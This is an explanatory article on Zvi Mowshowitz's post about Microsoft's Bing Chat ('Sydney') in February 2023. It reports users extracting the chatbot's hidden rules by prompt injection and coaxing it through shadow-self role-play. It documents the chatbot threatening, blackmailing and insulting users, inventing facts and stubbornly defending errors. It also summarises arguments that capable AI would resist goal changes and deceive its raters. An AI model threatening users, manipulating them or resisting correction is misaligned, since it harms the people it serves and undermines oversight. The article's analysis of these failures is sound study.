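# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #1: Sydney and Bing" and the Bing chatbot episode of February 2023

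## The post and the chatbot it was about

*AI #1: Sydney and Bing* is a long blog post by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, published on 21 February 2023. Its main subject is Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine two weeks earlier and later renamed Copilot. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot made threats, insulted them or declared its love. In some of these it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and people soon used that name for its emotional, combative persona. Mowshowitz gathered the conversations, the press coverage and the competing explanations.

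People still disagree about whether the episode was evidence of misalignment, poor deployment, or both. Misalignment roughly means that a system's behavior or goals differ from what its makers intended, though people in this debate use the word in different, narrower senses. Those who blame poor deployment say Microsoft released the product to the public before it was ready.

Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* and cross-posts to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Many of his readers in early 2023 knew him for his posts on COVID-19. He had written about AI only occasionally, including a piece on how users got around ChatGPT's restrictions on the day of its release. In the new post he called himself an amateur, said he was not up to speed on technical matters, and warned that writing quickly had left experts little chance to correct him. He wrote it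 for people who did not know LessWrong's ideas. He had not yet been able to try the new Bing, so everything he reports about its behaviour comes from other people's screenshots, transcripts and articles, many of them already compiled by a LessWrong user. The post is a good guide to what people were showing one another that week.

Mowshowitz divided the post under twenty headings. The first eight deal with Bing, and the rest cover topics such as jobs, share prices, the military use of AI and human extinction. He left out most technical material and most proposals for making AI safer, and he asked readers not to focus on his conclusion.

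*AI #1* became the first issue of a weekly series. In *AI #197*, dated 3 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) complained of being behind because too many big things were happening. The series had by then published 197 issues in a little over 197 weeks. Some of the original headings, such as "They Took Our Jobs", are still in use. *Pick Your Poison*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, put his total output at more than five long posts a week and called him the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle.

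### How a chatbot of this kind works

The explanations of Sydney's behaviour depend on a few technical ideas, starting with the base model. This is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks one likely word, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. A base model has no settled character and will continue whatever opening it is given, whether of a legal brief or a quarrel.

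Developers have two main ways of turning this into an assistant. In fine-tuning, they continue the same training on a small set of chosen examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant replies politely, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate or compare the model's replies. The developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot towards replies with high predicted scores. Unlike fine-tuning, RLHF also penalises bad replies that the model tends to give, so it can train out habits for which nobody thought to write a counterexample.

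Mowshowitz raised a concern about RLHF in a footnote that extended well beyond Bing. He thought the method was good at producing output that raters like but much less good at shaping the internal workings that produce it. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent system trained this way would end up deceiving its raters.

The company running a deployed model puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Microsoft called its version the metaprompt. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer, posted part of Bing Chat's metaprompt on his weblog on 9 February. It is a list of plain English sentences: Sydney is the chat mode of Bing, it identifies as "Bing Search", it does not disclose the name Sydney, and it declines requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

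Bing Chat also had retrieval, meaning that when a question called for recent information, the system ran a web search and added the results to the model's input. This let it answer questions about last week's news, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. It also meant that anything the public wrote about Bing Chat could appear in its input a few days later.

The model receives Microsoft's hidden rules, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the search results as one long text. It gives Microsoft's rules more weight than the rest only because it was trained to. A user can therefore type an instruction that conflicts with the rules, and the model will sometimes follow it instead. This is called prompt injection. The model's earlier replies also influence its later ones, so a conversation that has turned strange tends to get stranger.

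When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, it did not say whether the underlying model had been through RLHF. It described a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, and called its own techniques for working with that model Prometheus. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that the model had not been through RLHF, and Mowshowitz thought this was the most likely explanation for what followed.

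### From the launch to the limits

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It opened a limited preview on desktop computers, started a waiting list and said it would expand access to millions of people in the coming weeks. It also promised improved safety and safeguards against harmful content.

The chatbot's hidden rules were out within a day. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, extracted them by prompt injection on 8 February, and another user, Marvin von Hagen, did the same on the 9th and posted the result on Twitter. A list of rules recited by a chatbot is weak evidence of its real instructions, because language models readily make up plausible text, and Mowshowitz advised doubt about one such list in his post. But Microsoft's director of communications confirmed to *The Verge* on 14 February that the rules Liu extracted were genuine.

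Hostile conversations began to spread around 13 February, probably because more people could use the chatbot. Willison, in *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"* (2023), wrote on the 15th that people on the waiting list had started to get access that week. If so, the first days were quiet more because few people had access than because the chatbot behaved well. By the 15th, von Hagen had asked the chatbot about himself and received a threat over his tweet.

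Microsoft's first account of the trouble also came on Wednesday the 15th, the date Fortune (2023) gives for the company's statement. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* is cheerful in tone. Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries, and 71% of the ratings on the AI-written answers were a thumbs up. Further down, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside the "designed tone". It said this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model at times reflected the user's tone. Getting the model to reflect a user's tone took a lot of prompting, the company added, so most users would never see it happen.

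Both causes are plausible for a system that continues the text it is given, but they are incomplete because they leave out how Microsoft had trained the model and why ChatGPT, which people had been provoking since November, did not behave this way. The 71% figure doesn't help either, because it covers answers of every kind, most of them presumably to ordinary searches.

In the statement, Microsoft also thanked testers for pushing the system's limits and mentioned that a few chats had lasted two hours. The next day *The New York Times* published a two-hour chat in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

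On Friday 17 February Microsoft limited everyone to five turns per chat and fifty per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users had to clear the conversation at the end of each chat. Microsoft also had the chatbot end the conversation when users asked about its feelings. In its notice, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the company again attributed the trouble to long sessions, and said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of chats ran to fifty messages or more. Those figures explain why a low cap would annoy few people, but not why Microsoft set it at five after saying the trouble began at fifteen. Perhaps it wanted a wide margin after a bad week, or perhaps some of the trouble was starting earlier than it had said.

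Users complained, and within days Microsoft partly relaxed its chat limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the new limits of six turns per chat and sixty chats per day, with a planned increase to a hundred chats per day. Microsoft announced the changes in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, where it referred to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate chats. It also began testing a setting that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies.

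By the start of June, Microsoft allowed thirty turns per chat and three hundred per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Thirty turns was twice the length at which Microsoft had first found the problem, so the company must have been relying on something other than short chats to keep Sydney from appearing.

Mowshowitz wrote soon after the first limits took effect, and he judged them mostly as a prospective customer. He expected the five-turn cap to prevent the strangest exchanges but also to make real research awkward, since people would keep losing their context. The daily cap would force heavy users to ration their questions, and he suspected it might be there partly to save money. He attributed the ban on talk about the chatbot itself to the "Fun Police", though he didn't think it would make the product less useful. He doubted that any of these restrictions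 would keep working. He argued that nobody understands what goes on inside these models, and that attempts to control them or make them hide things tend to fail. He pointed to a Reddit post in which the suggested replies under a refusal apparently continued from where the refusal had stopped, and called this another security flaw.

Mowshowitz was relaxed about Bing's outbursts. If a search assistant sometimes replied with attitude, he would restart the chat. False statements bothered him much more, because they meant a user would have to check everything.

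### What else is in the post

Despite that calm, Mowshowitz had a very dark view of where AI is heading, which he had held since before Bing Chat existed. He was optimistic about jobs, expecting machines to make goods and services cheaper and people to move into work that few can now afford to pay for, such as child care. He was not optimistic about the speed of change. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which AI drives economic growth above 10% a year while people keep some control, from a hard one, in which a system passes a threshold, improves itself and escapes control in days or less. If there was a takeoff at all, he expected a hard one. He argued that an AI of any design could have any final goal, and that almost any goal, pursued capably enough, gives a system reason to preserve itself, resist changes to the goal and gather resources and power. He concluded that a sufficiently capable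 AI kills everyone by default, and that people get only one attempt at building one that does not. The race between companies angered him because he thought every advance in capability leaves less time to learn how to build such an AI, and every extra competitor makes a fatal mistake more likely. He called Elon Musk's decision to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google the most damaging mistake in the history of the subject, attacked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for saying he was excited to start a new race, and urged readers not to work on making AI more capable.

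Mowshowitz said he would state parts of this view without defending them, and none of it depends on Bing Chat. He did not think Sydney was dangerous. If it had begun to hunt down its users, he wrote, Microsoft could simply have switched it off. He was interested in the fact that a harmless system had frightened people who had never worried about AI before, and he hoped it might work as a fire alarm. He also feared that companies would instead learn to suppress the visible signs of trouble and everyone would feel safe again. A commenter on the post, Doug S., described a best case in which every AI that its makers had failed to align would misbehave as obviously as Bing's chatbot, so nobody could build a useful one without solving alignment first.

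## What the published conversations and the press coverage show

Mowshowitz took most of his examples from a list that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had posted on LessWrong. Hubinger began with seven conversations and later added four more. He could not be certain that all eleven were real, but he included only examples with screenshots. He thought they would be hard for a person to fake, because they shared the same failings and the same habits of machine-written text, such as heavy repetition. He was looking for behaviour that Microsoft presumably did not want, so the list does not show how often the chatbot behaved well.

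The users on the list varied widely in how much they provoked the chatbot's replies. In one conversation the chatbot called its user a rude liar and not a real person, but Mowshowitz pointed out that this user had indeed lied, claiming to be someone else and to have superpowers. Another user asked the chatbot to translate a text that apparently described it as sick and violent, and it refused, protesting that it only wanted to help. In a third conversation, which contained no threats, the chatbot told a man named Adam that he was its favourite user and invented summaries of their chats at Halloween and Christmas, when he could not yet have used it.

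### Von Hagen, *Avatar* and Lazar

In the first conversation on the list, the chatbot threatened Marvin von Hagen, the student in Germany who had posted its rules. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, he asked the chatbot about himself five days after that post, after joking with friends about what AI systems thought of each of them. In the version that Willison copied out, von Hagen asked a loaded question about what the chatbot knew and thought of him, and whether protecting its rules from him mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched for his name, found his tweet about its rules and called him a potential threat. It wrote that its rules came first, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

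Much of that reply came from text the model had been given. The choice between rules and harm came from von Hagen's question, and the tweet came from the search. The middle of the reply closely follows Microsoft's hidden instructions on harmful requests, including the one about creative writing for politicians. The model itself added the suspicion and the threat to report him. The reply also opens with a greeting that Microsoft's instructions reserved for the start of a conversation, so it was very probably the first message of the chat. If so, Microsoft's explanation, which blamed sessions of fifteen or more questions, does not account for it.

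Von Hagen got this kind of answer more than once. TIME quotes a reply that praises him as talented and adventurous but still calls him a potential threat, and The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* has a third wording. In a chat that NDTV reported, he told the chatbot it was bluffing, and it answered that it could publish his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. The accusation was therefore probably not a one-time result. But when Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked about von Hagen, the chatbot said that the tweet did not bother it and that he seemed friendly and intelligent. The answers may have differed because von Hagen had introduced himself to the chatbot while Thompson was asking about somebody else, or the difference may have been chance.

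In the second case, a Reddit user asked about showings of *Avatar*, in the English town of Blackpool according to Fortune (2023). The chatbot replied that the new film was not out yet and would be released on 16 December 2022, although it gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot changed its answer for the current year to 2022 and defended that year for the rest of the argument. It suggested that the user's phone had a virus, complained that the user was wasting its time, and finally asked for an apology, with a button the user could click to give one.

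The user's messages, as Willison reproduces them, are short and mild, and one assures the chatbot of the user's good intentions, so Microsoft's explanation that the model reflected its user's tone does not fit. The disagreement itself is the more likely cause, because a model that builds on its own earlier replies will tend to keep defending a mistake it has already defended several times. Fortune was careful to say that users had "allegedly" had such conversations. Willison considered whether this one was a prank but decided it was genuine because it resembled the other examples and the user had an ordinary Reddit history.

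Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording, which is better evidence than a screenshot (Lazar, 2023). In it, the chatbot tells him that it can blackmail, hack, expose and ruin him, and then the message disappears. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the message was replaced by a stock reply in which the chatbot said it did not know how to discuss the topic. Evidently, some kind of filter was checking the text only after it appeared on the screen. Kevin Roose and Thompson also saw messages vanish this way. Microsoft had therefore expected at least some output bad enough to delete.

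Lazar posted a second chat in which the chatbot threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Roose, so the conversation had evidently turned to Roose's article by then. He worried that people would use such systems to manipulate others on a mass scale, but he did not conclude that AI was coming to get anyone.

### Roose's two hours

Roose's conversation is easier to examine than the others because *The New York Times* printed all of it, about 10,000 words. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen other people's screenshots and wanted to test the limits of what the chatbot would say. He began the conversation on the evening of Valentine's Day, after dinner with his wife.

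Roose's opening questions, about the chatbot's name and rules, got tame answers. The chatbot said it trusted the Bing team, would not change its rules, and wanted the ability to see pictures more than any other new ability. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot looked the term up, summarised it and described itself as just a chat mode, but then wondered whether it had a shadow self after all. Roose encouraged it to speak as its shadow self. It warned him that this would not be its real self, then said in that role that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive, which gave the *Times* its headline. Mowshowitz thought this was a very good answer. When the chatbot added that its shadow self would like to be human, he put that down to the training data.

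Next Roose asked the chatbot to name specific destructive acts. It began a list, which the filter removed. Roose asked again as a hypothetical, and this time the list stayed on the screen. It included deleting Bing's data, spreading malware and setting up fake accounts to bully people. He asked for something more extreme, and the filter removed an answer about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes. The chatbot asked to change the subject. When Roose pressed on, it called him pushy and manipulative and told him to leave it alone.

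He apologised, they agreed to be friends, and he asked about the junior employees who had built it. The chatbot named an Alice, a Bob and a Carol, later giving them the surnames Smith, Jones and Lee, and told a funny story about each. Alice, Bob and Carol are stock names in cryptography textbooks, which delighted Mowshowitz. The chatbot had made up these colleagues and the jokes it shared with them as fluently as it had described its desires a few minutes earlier, so there is no more reason to believe in the desires than in the colleagues.

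In Mowshowitz's account, the reporter confirms that he is Sydney's friend and asks for something it has never told anyone. This omits the chatbot's offer to tell him a secret. The chatbot had ended a reply by asking whether Roose trusted and liked it. When he said that he did, it asked whether it could tell him a secret. He agreed, and it said that it was Sydney and was in love with him. Roose had supplied the friendly talk, but the chatbot introduced both the secret and the subject of love.

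Roose tried five times to change the subject. He first asked about the chatbot's new responsibilities, then asked for any other topic, then suggested films and programming languages, and each reply returned to love. The fifth time, he asked for help buying a rake, and the chatbot searched the web and gave him a page of sensible advice. It returned to love only after Roose remarked that it seemed to want to talk about something else. His column leaves this out and describes Sydney as refusing to drop the subject.

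### How the press told it

Mowshowitz headed his account "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". He thought Roose had worked on the chatbot just as reporters work on people, by pretending to be interested and asking easy questions until the source relaxed and started talking again. The charge is partly a joke, since there was nobody to betray, but it fairly describes how Roose got the dark material. A language model has learned from many human exchanges how people respond to sympathy and pressure, so an interviewer's technique can work on it too. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) read the same conversation through the rules of improvised theatre, where performers accept whatever their partner offers and build on it.

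Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, admitted much of this himself. He wrote that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, that most people would never spend two hours on such questions, and that it could not carry out anything on its lists. He did not think it was sentient, and he suggested that his questions about dark fantasies might have made the later replies more likely. He overstated his case when he wrote that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere", since it followed an apology, an agreement to be friends and an exchange about trust. His complaint that the chatbot kept returning to love after he objected was better founded. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that he did not know why it had happened, but that the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

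Mowshowitz admired the *Times*'s decision to print the whole transcript and preferred its coverage to the Associated Press's, "hands down". The AP had an equally strange story but only described it. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, O'Brien reported that the chatbot might insult users' looks or compare them to Hitler, as it had done to him. It also denied its past mistakes and claimed to have evidence connecting him to a murder in the 1990s.

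He was right, because the insults are hard to judge without knowing what came before them. According to an NPR report carried by WFAE (2023), the chatbot turned hostile only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on it, given how many of its answers were wrong. The question was somewhat provocative, but reasonable for a technology reporter to ask. O'Brien said in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* that he found the exchange deeply unsettling, even though he knew the chatbot could not think or feel.

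Mowshowitz was harder on Bloomberg. By his account, Bloomberg reported that the chatbot had described itself as having a split personality with a shadow self called Venom. He said Bloomberg also raised the question of sentience and compared the chatbot's behaviour to a psychopath's. He replied that having no conscience is the default for any computer system, and that expecting empathy from a language model is close to a category error. Mowshowitz thought Bloomberg was describing Roose's chat, but Venom came from Thompson's.

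Thompson had first argued with the chatbot, which told him that he could not change its rules and asked why he was such a bad researcher. He got further in a new session by sympathising with it and asking it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. The chatbot named this character Venom and suggested how Venom might punish Kevin Liu, the student who had first extracted the rules, for instance by spreading embarrassing falsehoods. It added that it did not think this would be nice. Because Venom was a villain in a story Thompson had requested, "split personality" is a poor description.

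Thompson compared the experience to *Hades*, a video game in which the player repeatedly dies and restarts but keeps some of what they have gained as the story advances. He too had to keep restarting, and each time he knew a little more about how to bring Sydney back. Web searches set him back because the model seemed to give most weight to the latest text, so a page of search results tended to turn Sydney into Bing again. This is probably why asking about a rake worked for Roose. Mowshowitz quoted the comparison at length under the heading "Sydney the Game".

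The hours of practice this game required give some support to the view that users created Sydney, but Thompson also got hostility without asking for a villain. In his last chat he called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise, and it told him that he was not a good person and that it would block him.

### Did the users lead it there?

Users had more or less asked for some of the most quoted lines. Roose asked the chatbot for a shadow self, and Thompson asked it for an opposite. Mowshowitz thought that a reporter at *The Verge* had clearly primed the chatbot before it claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. He also advised readers not to take a language model's answers too seriously when someone has asked it directly how it feels. That advice applies to another famous exchange, in which a user showed the chatbot that it could not remember earlier chats and asked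 how this felt. The chatbot ended up asking why it had to be Bing Search.

That explanation does not cover the *Avatar* conversation or one reported by Dazed, in which a technology journalist disagreed with the chatbot about the history of his high school and it told him that he was making himself look foolish. According to Fortune, the chatbot told a *Washington Post* reporter that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the reporter had merely identified themselves as a journalist. A LessWrong user who had tried it only about four times said that it became suspicious over an innocent question about pictures made from keyboard characters. These people had at most contradicted the chatbot, questioned it or said who they were, as anyone using a search engine that gets facts wrong eventually will.

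On LessWrong, one commenter complained that in most such examples a person had tried hard to coax the AI into misbehaving. Another replied that many users in Hubinger's examples were indeed provoking the chatbot, but that they were triggering a tendency it already had, as someone might provoke a troubled person by knowing what upsets them. The second commenter wrote that the same messages would produce nothing similar in ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and that a user had to ask for an evil character, or do something equivalent, to make those systems malicious.

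The commenter was relying on experience, and the comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT could not search the web and so could never have found von Hagen's tweet. Still, Willison noted that ChatGPT had produced nothing like the range of strange screenshots in the months since its release that Bing had in a few days. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the February launch, so the publicity cannot have created the problem. The reply is therefore persuasive about the insults and threats, but weaker about the dark fantasies, because people had already got ChatGPT to produce violent material that its rules prohibited.

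The published conversations don't show how common this behavior was. People post their strangest conversations, others pass on the strangest of those, and Hubinger and Mowshowitz then chose from what had spread. When the Associated Press asked the chatbot for comment, the passage of its reply quoted by Willison (2023) included a request not to "cherry-pick the negative examples", which was a sound point about sampling. Roose had used Bing for a week before Valentine's Day and liked it enough to switch from Google, and he wrote that most journalists had found it similarly cheerful and helpful in their first tests. A LessWrong commenter reported one defensive exchange in about a week of searches and friendly conversation. WHYY, however, says that many testers, including NPR's, had strange experiences.

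The conversations were not independent of one another. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, published in 2024, lists an Ars Technica article of 14 February about the chatbot's reaction to an earlier article from the same site. Someone also gave the chatbot Willison's own post, which it dismissed as fiction. From about 14 February, asking the chatbot about itself could supply it with descriptions of its worst behaviour.

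Nobody outside Microsoft could rerun a conversation to settle such questions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies, and Microsoft was changing the product as people tested it. Thompson found that reusing other people's prompts never seemed to work. One LessWrong commenter suggested that Microsoft publish each chat's random seed, the number that fixes those random choices, so that others could reproduce the chat. With the seed and a fixed version of the system, someone could have removed the loaded part of von Hagen's question and checked whether the threat remained. Microsoft could have counted hostile replies far more easily than anyone collecting screenshots. Its posts that month gave the share of answers that users had liked and the share of chats that ran long, but no figure for threats or insults.

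## How the chatbot was built and released

Outsiders had to infer how Microsoft had made the chatbot from its behaviour. The most influential attempt was a long LessWrong comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen suspected that the model had never been through RLHF. Mowshowitz quoted the comment at length and put "the bulk of the probability" on this explanation. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that it matched some of his own suspicions.

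### Branwen's hypothesis

Branwen tried to explain why two chatbots built on OpenAI's technology behaved so differently. He proposed that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, connected it to live search and launched it to beat Google.

He thought OpenAI and Microsoft were allies who shared as little as they could. In his account, Microsoft received perhaps just a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network at some stage of its training, and did not get working code for RLHF or the user feedback and contractors' work that had gone into ChatGPT. He inferred that the model was GPT-4 partly because Microsoft called it more powerful than ChatGPT and Nadella would neither confirm nor deny the name. The model's writing also reminded him of a larger version of the original GPT-3, especially in its repetitiveness.

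Branwen doubted that Microsoft had used RLHF mainly because of the schedule. ChatGPT's success had surprised everyone, and Microsoft launched its rival about ten weeks later. In a footnote, he allowed that the work might have taken six months, since Nadella had seen the model the previous summer. He considered even that short, because OpenAI and DeepMind had been working on learning from human preferences since 2016 or 2017. RLHF is also complicated and unstable, whereas fine-tuning needs only suitable text and the training code a team already has. He argued that an engineer with a hard deadline would fine-tune the model on whatever dialogues were available.

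Such a model would be good at ordinary conversation but keep everything else the base model had learned, including how angry, manipulative or lovesick people write, and an emotional chat could bring that out.

Branwen also argued that bad chats get worse because of what engineers call the DAgger problem, named after an algorithm meant to fix it. A model trained by imitation learns from good conversations, so its training includes few examples of what to do after a bad reply of its own. Once it writes one, the conversation no longer resembles its training examples, and its next reply is more likely to be bad too.

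A toy calculation shows how quickly bad replies can accumulate in a long chat. If each reply has a 1% chance of going wrong, and every reply after the first bad one is also bad, a five-turn chat contains about 0.15 bad replies on average and a thirty-turn chat about 4.2. The longer chat has six times as many turns but almost thirty times as many bad replies. If the model recovered immediately after every mistake, the averages would be 0.05 and 0.3.

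RLHF can reward a model for recovering from its own mistakes. Branwen thought this was why ChatGPT tended to recover after it started behaving oddly, and he called Microsoft's cap on chat length a crude substitute for such training. But if the chatbot's threat to von Hagen was its first reply in that chat, drift over a long conversation can't explain it. The explanation under this hypothesis would have to be that fine-tuning left hostile characters in the model.

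### Other explanations

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed ChatGPT's guardrails. He suggested four possible reasons, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM. Microsoft might have released a new model, possibly GPT-4, without any guardrails. It might have found the existing filter too annoying for a search engine, or switched it off during the limited release to learn what could go wrong. Or it might have relied on written instructions for filtering and failed to foresee the problems.

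Marcus added that Microsoft might have put RLHF from an older model on top of a newer one and found that it no longer worked. Reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to small changes. He gave the example of a DeepMind system that set records on Atari games but failed at Breakout when someone moved the paddle up a few pixels.

Whether Marcus or Branwen was right affects what the episode shows about RLHF, the main method of making chatbots behave. If Microsoft used RLHF and still got Sydney, the method had failed on a stronger model. A LessWrong commenter pointed out to Branwen that the episode is not evidence against RLHF if Microsoft skipped it. Branwen replied that people who got around ChatGPT's rules had already shown the method's problems.

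Mowshowitz said Narayanan's explanations were real possibilities but none was acceptable. He accepted that no hired team could find faults as well as the whole internet, but thought Microsoft could have tested the chatbot far better.

### What came out later

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version of it, as Branwen had originally thought. By then he had begun to doubt this, because an anonymous source had told him the model was not GPT-4, and he had settled on a GPT-3 model with extra training instead. After the confirmation, he guessed that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy from partway through GPT-4's training, which would explain why Sydney did not seem as clever as the finished model.

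The absence of RLHF is much less certain. Branwen later added at the top of his comment that it had "now been confirmed", and referred readers to evidence further down. That evidence is suggestive, but it includes no statement from either company that the launch model was trained without RLHF.

Part of that evidence is an account by Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for new models at Microsoft. Her team had the OpenAI model play a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. They rewrote expert labelling guidelines as instructions so that the same model could identify Bing's bad replies, then used the results to test improvements. Bird mentioned fine-tuning in partnership with OpenAI but never reinforcement learning. Branwen took this omission as a sign that the model had not had RLHF. He also argued that a model with RLHF would not have produced thousands of violations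 so easily, but Bird had only called the conversations potentially harmful. The omission is better evidence, but it is not strong because people sometimes use "fine-tuning" loosely to include RLHF.

Bird's account also counts against Mowshowitz's summary of the hypothesis, in which Microsoft put the product together with "minimal or no rail guards". Microsoft had guardrails but had built them mainly for other dangers, and her main example was a user who wants help planning an attack on a school. Mikhail Parakhin, a manager on the Bing project, wrote on Twitter that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues, and that this kind of trouble was "a genuine surprise". He said that most chats lasted one to three turns, so the team had only recently noticed the drift in long ones, and that its automated attacker had been less creative than real users.

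Parakhin's diagnosis was close to Branwen's. He thought that in a long argument the model became confused about who had said what and continued the pattern, sometimes by predicting the user's next message instead of replying. On 1 March he wrote that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so Microsoft was using some form of RLHF within about three weeks of the launch. Branwen took the wording to mean that Microsoft might not have used any before. That is possible, but Parakhin could equally have been describing new versions of a model that Microsoft had trained with RLHF from the start.

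Stronger evidence about the release came in June 2023, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. Warren covered the story for *The Verge* in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, and Branwen copied out the key passages. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI warned Microsoft early that year about releasing a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 without further training, and said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Microsoft released the chatbot despite the warning.

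Branwen called this further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But it isn't clear from the passages what kind of training was missing, and a model with a little RLHF might also have needed more. The passages are stronger evidence of poor deployment, because OpenAI had predicted roughly what went wrong. But the sources were anonymous, and anyone at OpenAI had reason to prefer an account in which Microsoft ignored good advice. The *Journal* also described a guarded partnership, much like the one Branwen had imagined, in which only a few teams at Microsoft could see the inner workings of OpenAI's models.

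Branwen wrongly concluded that the leaked rules were fake, because Parakhin had remarked that the real prompt would contain some sample exchanges. Another LessWrong user objected that he had extracted the text many times, that it had changed when Microsoft updated Bing, and that he had found a sample exchange in it. Branwen then retreated to saying that the leaks were neither wholly real nor complete, and so useless to him. Microsoft had already confirmed that the rules Liu extracted were genuine. That also weakens Branwen's suggestion that the name Sydney kept surfacing because it was in the fine-tuning dialogues, since the name could have come from the rules the model was given at the start of every chat.

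Branwen probably also overstated the rush. Parakhin described "gradual iterations" that began with an older model called Turing-Megatron, so Microsoft had not built the whole chatbot in the ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Bird said Microsoft and OpenAI had tested the new model together, which is more cooperation than Branwen assumed.

### The tests in India

According to Parakhin, Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Yet in November 2022, about a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user had complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. The hostile behaviour was therefore older than the race that ChatGPT set off, though it isn't clear which model that user was talking to. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credited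 Marcus with pointing out the signs of an earlier test.

An account of GPT-4 being tested in India became public in June 2024 in a *New York Times* article (Roose, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Roose that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing there in 2022 without approval from the deployment safety board. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the board to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

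Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the *Times* published the story, he said Bing had run a small test that "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article includes only the denial.

Some later reports get this order wrong. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says Microsoft confirmed the test only after an investigation by *The New Yorker* in April 2026, but Microsoft had confirmed it nearly two years earlier. The magazine's new information was mostly about OpenAI's own board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee asks a director, Tasha McCauley, whether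 she knows about "the breach" in India. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a then-forthcoming book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, had already mentioned that omission too. It also says that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned the committee had approved only one.

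OpenAI warned Microsoft about the launch, but the safety process the two companies shared had already failed once, and OpenAI's chief executive had not told his board. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post later found it infuriating that neither company had explained what went wrong.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The last part of Branwen's hypothesis was live search. Mowshowitz discussed it under the heading "Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", suggesting that Bing was in effect using published records of its chats as memory and training. When it read reports that it was crazy, it would conclude that it was supposed to act that way. He thought this was probably technically accurate and might apply to other AI systems. He also mentioned the "Waluigi effect", then a new name for the idea that teaching a model one character makes its opposite easier to bring out.

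Reports of Sydney's outbursts can influence a chatbot through search, which serves as a form of memory, or separately through training. When Bing searches the web during a chat, it may find these reports and produce another outburst, which someone may publish and a later search may find. This process does not change the model. Developers also collect the same articles and screenshots along with the rest of the internet and train later models on them.

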